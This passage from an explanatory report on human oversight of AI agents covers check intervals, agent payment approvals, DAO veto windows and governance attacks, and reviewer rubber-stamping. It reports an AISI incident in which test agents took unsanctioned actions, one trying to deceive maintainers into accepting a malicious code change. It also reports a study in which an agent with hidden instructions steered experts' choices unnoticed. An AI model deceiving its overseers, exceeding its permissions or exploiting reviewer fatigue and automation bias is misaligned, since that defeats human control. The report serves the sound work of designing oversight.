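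Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The pattern fits that interpretation, but it also has more mundane explanations. Someone who approves every command can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users eventually changing the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions and people who give up after ten may also have differed from the start.

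Why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do it. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Much of this is ordinary collaboration, and the study did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

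Someone also has to be watching the agent to interrupt it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Nuro's research agents work overnight. A person who first sees the result in the morning can only review finished work, even if the software has a stop button.

The agent can reduce this dependence by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

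### How far apart to put the checks

Between approving every step and approving only the result, a designer can schedule a check every so many steps. A simple model gives the best interval. Suppose that each check costs c, that errors arise at a rate of λ per step, and that an error spoils every step after it until the next check, each of which costs r to redo. With a check every k steps, checking costs c/k per step. An error is as likely to fall early in the interval as late, so on average it spoils about k/2 steps. The total is

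cost per step = c/k + λ × r × k/2.

Longer intervals reduce the checking cost and raise the rework cost. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

k = √(2c/λr).

If a check takes as much work as redoing two steps (c = 2, r = 1) and the agent makes an error in one step out of 100 (λ = 0.01), the best interval between checks is √400, or 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Rework, per step | Total |
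|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

The designer doesn't need precise estimates, because an interval half or twice the ideal length raises the total by only a quarter. Because of the square root, an agent whose error rate falls by three quarters should run only twice as long between stops.

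The formula assumes a reviewer who notices every error. A reviewer who catches half the errors at each check needs an average of two checks to catch one, so the average error spoils 1.5k steps instead of 0.5k. The best interval drops to about 12 steps, and even at that interval the cost per step rises from 0.20 to 0.35. This calculation assumes that an error missed at one check is just as likely to be caught at the next, and that the reviewer stays equally alert all day. If frequent checks make the reviewer careless, shortening the interval may not help.

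Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model after observing that participants usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it did not, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds the time spent searching for the error, which also grows with the interval between checks. In the simple formula, r would then include the time to inspect a step as well as the time to redo it, and the checks would be closer together.

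Their model also lets the agent's accuracy vary from step to step, and covers a task of fixed length with a check at the end. To place the other checks, the software works backwards. It calculates the cheapest place for the next check from each step near the end, then uses those results to do the same for earlier steps. This method, called dynamic programming, can put checks close together where the agent is unreliable and further apart elsewhere, whereas the formula gives one interval for the whole task.

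Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and simulated agents. The agents filled a shopping cart in 8 steps with 87.5% accuracy per step, edited an image in 12 steps with 91%, and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16 steps with 93%. At those rates, about a third of runs would finish without an error. If a check takes 10 seconds, the simple formula puts one about every three steps in the shopping task and every five in the other two. This calculation uses the researchers' redo times and leaves out the search.

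Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they confirmed only at the end. Each check was also 38% quicker because there was less to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When it went wrong late, they increased the time by 4.5%, since the final check would soon have caught the error anyway. Zhou and colleagues argue that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, which a person could correct by reviewing the plan before the agent begins.

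The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact spacing. Participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so evenly spaced checks might have done just as well. The researchers also planted an error in six of every seven trials, more than even these unreliable agents would have made. The advantage could vanish with a better agent. At the 1% error rate in the table, the simple formula would place no check inside a 16-step task.

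### When the work cannot be redone

Both models measure only time. In both, the only harm from a mistake is the time it takes to redo the work. That is reasonable for a draft or a shopping cart, but not for an action that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Such a check belongs immediately before the action, because after an earlier check the agent could still change what it is about to do.

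There need not be many of these stops. In Anthropic's February study, Claude judged that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared irreversible. Nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where people can undo most things. An agent that sends letters and pays grants would take irreversible actions far more often.

Payment companies have had to decide what a person should approve when an agent buys something. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure login, is developing common standards that draw on AP2 and a Mastercard design. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy.

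If the user is present, they approve the purchase at the last step before the sale. The shop signs the exact basket and price, and the user approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The approval contains a digital fingerprint of that basket. If the agent presents the approval with a different basket, the fingerprints do not match and the shop must refuse the sale.

If the user will be absent, they sign a mandate in advance that sets standing limits, and the agent signs the purchase itself. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists what the user can limit, including the amount of each payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, whom it may pay, which card or account it may use, and the dates when it may pay. In one example, the mandate allows up to $200 at a single shop for one hour, and the agent spends $199. Ordinary code checks the limits instead of a language model, so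 the agent does not interpret or enforce them. The shop runs the checks on the goods, and the company that supplies the payment credentials runs the checks on the money.

The user still approves less than they would at the checkout. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The payment software can easily check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if somebody has turned those words into a list of acceptable seats. To narrow this gap, the agent must first repeat back its understanding of what it should buy, and the user must confirm it. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also make the user return and approve the final purchase. This lets an outside party escalate the decision to the user, although the shop has an interest in making the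 sale.

A signature proves what the user agreed to, but the user may have agreed on the basis of a false description, so approvers still need good information. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed the current version of the protocol and, because no complete public deployment existed, tested attacks on a system they had built. They conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because the protocol does not protect the product descriptions and other information that shape a mandate before the user signs it.

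Once the money has gone, the parties can use the mandates and receipts that AP2 keeps to establish who approved what, but AP2 leaves others to settle disputes. EMVCo, the technical body of the major card networks, is developing a way for payment companies to register and look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Consumers seem to see the payment as a boundary. In a survey that PYMNTS reports, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise the payment.

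The association's committee could combine both kinds of approval by giving its bank a mandate for small grants and approving larger payments one by one just before they go out. A waiting period after approval would add another chance to cancel.

### A reviewer at the boundary

In July 2026, an agent tried to get past a stop at the boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source software project and tried to deceive people into accepting it. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found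 no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The maintainer had no part in AISI's test and could not see the agent's instructions or plan. But they did not need to work out what the agent had done or why, because they could see the proposed change and it could not enter the project without approval. The stranger who wanted the change had to justify it, so doubt was enough reason to refuse it.

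Interrupting the runs also worked, but later. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no software monitoring the agents for this behaviour in real time, and is now adding it along with tighter limits on internet access.

One refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, and the maintainer may have been unusually careful. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Some of the agents' other actions didn't need approval, so no reviewer had a chance to refuse them.

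For the association's 40 grants, the closest equivalent to the maintainer is a committee member who releases the payments from their own bank login. That person should compare the names, amounts and account numbers at the bank with the original applications, because a summary from the agent could repeat the agent's own mistake.

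## Delay, silence and what happens when nobody answers

The committee member who releases the association's 40 grants may be asleep, behind with other work or away for two weeks when the agent finishes its list. If the member doesn't reply, every payment is held up at an approval point but goes through at a veto point.

The reviewer from the start of this report stops 80% of harmful proposals and refuses 5% of acceptable ones. In this example, the agent again makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, but the reviewer now leaves some unanswered.

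| Proposals left unanswered | Harmful actions that go ahead, approval point | Harmful actions that go ahead, veto point | Acceptable actions blocked, approval point | Acceptable actions blocked, veto point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 49 | 49 |
| Half | 2 | 12 | about 515 | about 25 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 980 | 0 |

The default affects only the proposals that nobody answers, so the committee should choose it based on whether the agent should take this kind of action unsupervised. If half of 1,000 proposals go unanswered, a veto point lets through 490 more acceptable actions and 10 more harmful ones than an approval point. The veto point is better only if a harmful action does less than 49 times as much harm as an acceptable action does good.

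The table is based on the assumption that good and bad proposals are equally likely to go unanswered. But someone trying to cheat the fund would apply just before a holiday or when the queue was already long.

Overload is also harder to spot at a veto point than at an approval point, where the queue grows and applicants complain. When a veto holder is overloaded, proposals still go ahead on time, and the log looks the same whether the holder considered a proposal or never opened it.

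A timeout is the moment when the software stops waiting for an answer and applies the default. The default can be to approve or refuse the action, pass the question to a deputy, or take a smaller step, such as paying €100 of a €400 grant or hiding a post instead of deleting it. Stopping is not always safe, because an agent that halts halfway through moving the membership records may leave both the old and the new copy unusable. In that case, the default should be to finish or undo the move.

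### How a timelock works

The best-documented test of these defaults comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's members hold voting tokens, which anyone can usually buy. The DAO keeps its money in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run exactly as written. In many DAOs, the software carries out a proposal that wins a vote without anyone having to approve it further.

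A timelock is a smart contract that puts a veto window between the vote and its execution. It works like this:

1. A member submits a proposal containing the exact instructions to run, such as a transfer of 10,000 tokens to a particular account.
2. Members vote, and the software counts the votes.
3. If the proposal passes, anyone can ask the software to check the result and place the instructions in the timelock's queue.
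4. The delay runs. Anyone can read the instructions, and whoever has the power to cancel can remove them.
5. When the delay ends, anyone can trigger execution, and the timelock carries out the instructions.

OpenZeppelin, which supplies code for smart contracts, specifies in its documentation that the timelock itself must hold the assets. Otherwise, someone might be able to move them without waiting out the delay.

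The delay also lets people who dislike a decision withdraw their own deposits before it takes effect. Individual members can't withdraw a shared treasury, so protecting it requires somebody who can cancel the decision.

### Who can cancel

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the code and documentation of 48 DAOs with large treasuries, selected in May 2024. Half vote on the blockchain. The other 24 vote on an outside website, and a trusted group then carries out the result. This in effect gives them an approval point after the vote, because the result isn't carried out unless the group acts.

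In the 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain, a successful proposal goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Nine of them let the proposer cancel, which helps with honest mistakes but not with a malicious proposer. Eleven let a separate authority cancel, and some do both. Nine of the 24 have no delay between the result and execution, while the rest wait between one and three days. Across both kinds of DAO, 38 of the 48 let someone cancel a proposal.

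Two of the DAOs, Lido and Frax, also use voting by objection, in which a proposal passes unless the votes against it reach a quorum. This suits routine business that few members want to vote on. But only trusted parties may start such a vote, because otherwise an attacker could keep submitting harmful proposals until the members grew tired of voting them down and one passed.

The association's agent acts as the proposer at every veto point, and it can make proposals much faster than any DAO member. Limiting the number of pending actions would stop it from wearing out the committee, whether because of a fault or because an outsider was manipulating it.

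At Venus, a majority of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it and no money moved. Pahari and colleagues point out that the same power can cancel any proposal, including one that most members sincerely want. However, a vote is weak evidence of what members want when anyone can buy votes, so the Venus veto probably overrode bought votes more than members' views.

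They also reviewed ten past attacks in which somebody acquired enough tokens to push a proposal through. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Ten cases are too few to measure how much a veto helps. The attack on Yuan Finance succeeded because a holder with the power to cancel did not use it.

### Three attacks and their waiting periods

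Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority bypass the normal process after 24 hours, according to the security firm Halborn. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited 24 hours and took out a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at over a billion dollars. The attacker used it to hold a two-thirds majority for a single transaction, during which the proposal passed and took effect. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* estimates the loss at $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

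Beanstalk's 24-hour waiting period came before the decisive votes, so members could have read the proposal but had no sign that it would pass. A delay after the vote would have given them that warning. It would not have stopped the theft unless somebody could cancel the proposal, but it would have forced the attacker to repay the loan without using the stolen money.

At Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, the instructions changed after members had approved them. In May 2023, members voted for a proposal with a hidden function that many of them had overlooked. The attacker used it to delete the approved code and put different code in its place, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes when only about 70,000 legitimate ones existed, as Halborn explains. Blockworks, a news site, called this a bait and switch in *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance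 Tussle?*

A longer delay would not have solved this, because an attacker can make the switch at the last moment. AP2 avoids the problem for purchases by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact basket, and a DAO could tie each vote to the exact code in the same way. The association needs a similar rule that restarts the veto window if the agent changes the amount or bank account of a grant while the window is open.

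BonkDAO had no waiting period after the vote at all. It kept its treasury on a platform called Realms, where, according to Realms' *Instructions*, each instruction can have a "hold-up time" between approval and execution. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) lists the safeguards as BonkDAO had set them:

- A proposer had to hold 100 million BONK, the DAO's token. At the price the attacker paid, that was about $500.
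- Votes in favour had to reach 1% of all BONK, which cost far less to acquire than the treasury was worth.
- The hold-up time was zero seconds.
- No council or second group had to sign off a transfer from the treasury.

On 30 June 2026, an anonymous account submitted a proposal that it presented as a reform, with an instruction to transfer 4.4 trillion BONK to an account it controlled. On 4 and 5 July, a second account bought and borrowed just enough tokens to reach the 1%. QuillAudits estimates the cost at $4.4 million, but the analysis firm Chainalysis counts $8 million in purchases plus the borrowing, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO*. The second account cast the deciding vote on 6 July. When voting closed, roughly $20 million left the treasury in the same transaction.

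Anyone could have read the transfer instruction during those six days. A few members voted against the proposal, but their votes came to less than a thousandth of the attacker's. The proposal had almost no support until the last day, so members had little reason to organise against it.

BonkDAO acknowledged the loss just over eight hours after the vote closed, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account of the attack. A 24-hour delay might have left enough time to stop the transfer if somebody had also had the power to cancel it, though people notice an empty treasury sooner than a pending transfer. Solayer, which also uses Realms, waits 12 hours before a successful proposal can take effect.

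Late votes can also make a long voting period less useful by leaving opponents little time to respond. In July 2024, attackers at Compound, a lending service, lost two votes and then cast more than four-fifths of their support for a third proposal in its last 34 minutes. It passed narrowly. Compound had nobody who could veto it, and its members later voted to appoint someone. Some DAOs in the study by Pahari and colleagues have a simpler defence. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day.

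### How long the window should be

For a veto to work, somebody has to notice the bad action, and the holders then have to act before the window closes. Suppose the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, which means that an unnoticed action is equally likely to be discovered in any hour, however long it has already waited. If W is the length of the window, m the average time to notice and a the time the holders need to assemble, then for any window longer than a

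share of bad actions stopped = 1 − e^(−(W − a)/m).

If noticing a bad action takes 24 hours on average and the veto holders can act at once, a 48-hour window lets them stop 86% (1 − e⁻²) of bad actions. If they need 12 hours to assemble, only 36 hours are left for noticing, and the share falls to 78%.

A longer veto window stops more bad actions but delays every good one. Suppose 2% of the association's grants are fraudulent, each fraud costs €600, and each hour of delay costs an honest applicant €0.10, perhaps in late rent fees. Also suppose the veto holders need 12 hours and never veto an honest grant.

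| Window | Frauds stopped | Fraud losses per grant | Cost of delay per grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | €12.00 | €0.00 | €12.00 |
| 12 hours | 0% | €12.00 | €1.18 | €13.18 |
| 24 hours | 39% | €7.28 | €2.35 | €9.63 |
| 48 hours | 78% | €2.68 | €4.70 | €7.38 |
| 96 hours | 97% | €0.36 | €9.41 | €9.77 |
| One week | 99.8% | €0.02 | €16.46 | €16.48 |

A 12-hour window is worse than none, because it delays everybody and closes before the holders can meet. A one-week window stops nearly all the fraud but costs more than the fraud did. If p is the share of bad actions, L the loss from each and d the hourly cost of delaying a good one, the total is lowest at

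W = a + m × ln(pL / ((1 − p)dm)),

which is about 51 hours here. Because of the logarithm, a loss ten times as large adds only 55 hours. The committee should therefore give large grants a longer window than small ones, but not in proportion to their size.

Faster detection can make a much shorter delay sufficient. If an alert cut the average time to notice a bad action from 24 hours to 12, the 48-hour window would stop 95% of bad actions. Without the alert, the window would have to last 84 hours to stop as many.

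Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes an attack on Reserve, another crypto project, that seems to have failed because of an alert. Reserve's developers received the alert as soon as somebody posted a suspicious proposal, and they told the community. Members gathered enough votes to outweigh the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the alert system, so it has an interest in crediting the alert, and much less money was at stake than at BonkDAO.

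Sometimes outsiders are the ones who notice a problem. In August 2026, the crypto exchange Binance reported that its monitoring had detected a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury. According to *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026), fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect.

The formula's weakest assumption is that somebody will always notice eventually. If nobody ever looks at one action in five, no window can stop more than 80% of the bad ones, and the 48-hour window stops 62% instead of 78%. The committee would do better to make one named person responsible for reading the list each day, with a deputy for holidays, than to lengthen the window.

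### Holds and emergency stops

A temporary hold lets one person pause the countdown while others decide. In the example above, it would raise the share of bad actions stopped from 78% back to 86%, because the 12 hours the holders need to assemble would no longer count against the window.

A plan for Decentraland, a virtual world run by a DAO, would give any member 14 days to challenge a decision by the DAO's council, according to Goverland, a site that follows DAO votes. A challenge would freeze the decision during a seven-day vote on whether to veto it. One stubborn member could therefore delay any decision by a week, which matters little for a change to the forum's rules but a great deal when somebody needs a grant to pay rent. The association could instead let any committee member delay a grant by 24 hours, but only once per grant.

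The committee also has to decide what happens when a hold runs out without a decision. If the payment then goes through, the hold has only lengthened the veto window. If it doesn't, a single objection has turned the veto point into an approval point. The second rule suits large grants, because routine payments still go through without anyone's attention, while a questioned payment needs explicit approval.

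An emergency stop halts the whole system rather than one action. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on enough votes to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The operators paused Neutron, the blockchain the applications ran on, and then Cosmos Hub, a larger network connected to it. This limited the loss to $1.8 million, but it also stopped everyone else from using Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours.

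Because a stop of this kind hurts so many people, the people who can use it may hesitate, which gives an attacker more time. The association can make the decision easier by giving the agent separate access to the forum and the bank. A committee member who suspects fraud can then cut off payments without also stopping spam removal. Payments should stay off until a person turns them back on, because a fraudster could simply wait if they resumed automatically after a day.

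## Why approvals turn into rubber stamps

Waiting periods and holds give people time to judge a proposal, but many still approve it without judging it. Habit is only one cause, and a remedy for one cause may not address another.

### Repeated prompts

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Someone who has approved 60 harmless commands in a row has learned to expect another harmless one, and may approve the 61st before reading it.

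The 13.6% catch rate used in earlier examples comes from Anthropic's test of how well people review Claude Code's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

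The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that the testers refused.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the automated check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding this human review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

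The gain is so small partly because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Perhaps the commands that the check missed were less obviously dangerous, so a hurried person missed them too.

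Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could tiredness. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been rushing from the start.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked the same people over a five-day working week, using brain scans and eye tracking, and found that their attention to computer warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also heeded privacy warnings less as the weeks passed. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, which allows no overnight recovery, is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, though a night's sleep does not fully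 restore attention.

Anthropic's experiment was artificial, and the testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own customer records were at risk would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported its decision to make the automated check the default. Anthropic reports no false-veto rate for the testers or the check, so we can't tell how much useful work each would have blocked.

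If the testers refused safe commands about as often as ordinary users refuse permission requests (3%), they were at first over five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, so their early decisions still carried some information. After 50 prompts, they were less than twice as likely.

The automated check also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

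### When harm is rare

Participants in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in many ways, including how often something was wrong. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) isolated the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers gave up searching sooner when tools were rare, because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

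Part of the effect can come from a reviewer who is minimising mistakes. Suppose every proposal gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. If p is the share of proposals that are harmful, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by refusing whenever

chance of this impression from a harmful proposal ÷ chance of it from an acceptable one > (1 − p)/p.

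When half of all proposals are harmful, the ratio only has to exceed 1. When 1% are harmful, it has to exceed 99, so the reviewer needs much stronger grounds to refuse. If the impressions follow two normal distributions 2.5 standard deviations apart, this rule gives the following rates:

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Catch rate | False-veto rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.1% |

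The reviewer in the second row can tell good proposals from bad ones as well as the reviewer in the first, but refuses less often because a refusal is much more likely to be a mistake.

That is sensible only if both errors are equally bad. If missing a harmful proposal is 99 times as bad as a false veto, the best threshold at 1% is the one in the first row. A reviewer who considers how often harm has turned up, rather than how bad it would be, will approve too many proposals. The association's committee could easily make this mistake with large grants, where fraud is rare but expensive.

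Reviewers can therefore become less reliable as an agent improves. If they missed harmful proposals at the rates Wolfe's volunteers missed targets in images, cutting the share of proposals that are harmful from 10% to 1% would raise the share of harmful proposals they miss from 16% to 30%. The number of harmful actions that get through would still fall, from 16 to 3 in every 1,000 proposals, but only about fivefold, compared with a tenfold fall in harmful proposals.

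### Too much else to do

Reviewing is rarely anyone's only task. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) shows that having other tasks can make people worse at catching automation's failures. People in a simple flight simulator steered and managed the fuel while automation monitored for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. After about 20 minutes, they caught far fewer of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

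In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper linking automation research to AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user also has two jobs. The user wants the work finished but must authorise actions, check their accuracy and foresee their side effects. The association's moderators have a similar problem if they review the agent's proposals while answering members and calming arguments.

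The number of decisions also puts pressure on reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. At that pace, reviewers would need almost two years to clear an incident that produced 5,000 flags, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this volume forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp the agents' work or to hand more of the reviewing to other agents.

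Delay is also easier to see than the harm from a hasty approval, which may surface months later or never. Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a manager can see that lost time every day.

### Following the agent's lead

People often accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In a related effect called anchoring, people's judgement shifts towards an answer they saw before forming their own.

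Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from rubber-stamping. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with it. In another study, estate agents who were given listings with manipulated prices anchored to those prices as heavily as students did, but the agents largely denied it while the students admitted it.

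Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial that found a similar pattern with an AI agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

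Along the way, participants had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible answers. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes them, participants chose whether to

- measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare levels between farms or changes over time
- assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weight farms by production or count each one equally.

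In the experiment reported in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip decided which answer each participant's agent would favour, and a second flip decided which answer the final recommendation would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

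On the four choices about method, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that participants who had already taken one side switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other.

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted that choice by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Yet the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that the agent affected the outcome mainly through the earlier choices. The same could happen to a committee reviewing a ranked list of grant applicants. Its members may feel free to accept or reject the list,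 even though the agent settled much of the result when it chose how to rank the applicants.

When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its reviewers think independently just by asking them.

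The trial did not measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes, because both answers to every question were reasonable. Some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument. The participants knew statistics but not farming, and people who ran a cooperative might have held firmer views. Cornelißen also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

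Even so, most participants would apparently have approved the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way, so their agreement is weak evidence of which choice was better. If many organisations use the same agent, its leanings could also bias all their decisions in the same direction and look like independent agreement.

### What the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can't separate two proposals that look the same on the screen. Suppose a share q of harmful proposals look exactly like acceptable ones, and the reviewer refuses a share f of everything that looks acceptable. Even if they refuse every other harmful proposal,

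highest possible catch rate = (1 − q) + q × f.

If 70% of frauds look like honest applications in the agent's one-line summary, and the committee refuses 5% of applications that look honest, it can catch at most 33.5% of the frauds. Studying the summary longer or more closely won't raise that limit, because somebody has to open the rent demand and check whether it is genuine.

Often the information exists, but not in a form anyone can use. Mitchell and colleagues describe a stream of reasoning, plans, tool choices and messages, spread over several components and produced faster than a person can follow. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would do what its plan said, or assuming code was correct because it passed its tests.

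Explanations from the system under review may not prevent rubber-stamping. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Hidden information does not explain Anthropic's 13.6%, because the testers could see the whole command. Some may not have understood it, but Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous.

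### Permission to say no

Some reviewers see the problem and approve anyway, because refusing is difficult or seems pointless. In a 1966 experiment by Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. 21 of them set out to give it before the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. 16 of the 18 nurses did not follow the order. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't tell how much each one mattered. But having the right to question an order was not enough for the nurses in the first experiment.

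Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole modelled the difference in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which Pistillo and colleagues apply to AI agents. In the model, a manager has the final say over a subordinate's proposals. The manager learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed manager chooses for themselves. An uninformed manager accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, provided such proposals are good on average. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability

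(1 − E) × e.

If an agent analyses every grant proposal and a committee member studies only one in ten, the agent in effect decides the other 90%. Approving the rest is reasonable when most proposals are good and the member has no time to study them, because refusing them all would be worse.

Refusing can also create work for the reviewer. A committee member who rejects the agent's list of 40 grants on Friday may have to write another over the weekend while applicants ask where their money is. Mitchell and colleagues add that productivity targets discourage scrutiny, and that a reviewer who benefits from the agent's output has a reason not to intervene.

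### Losing the skill

The causes above can affect a reviewer on their first day, but supervision may also make people worse reviewers over the years. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Those people must step in when something unusual happens, after long periods with little practice.

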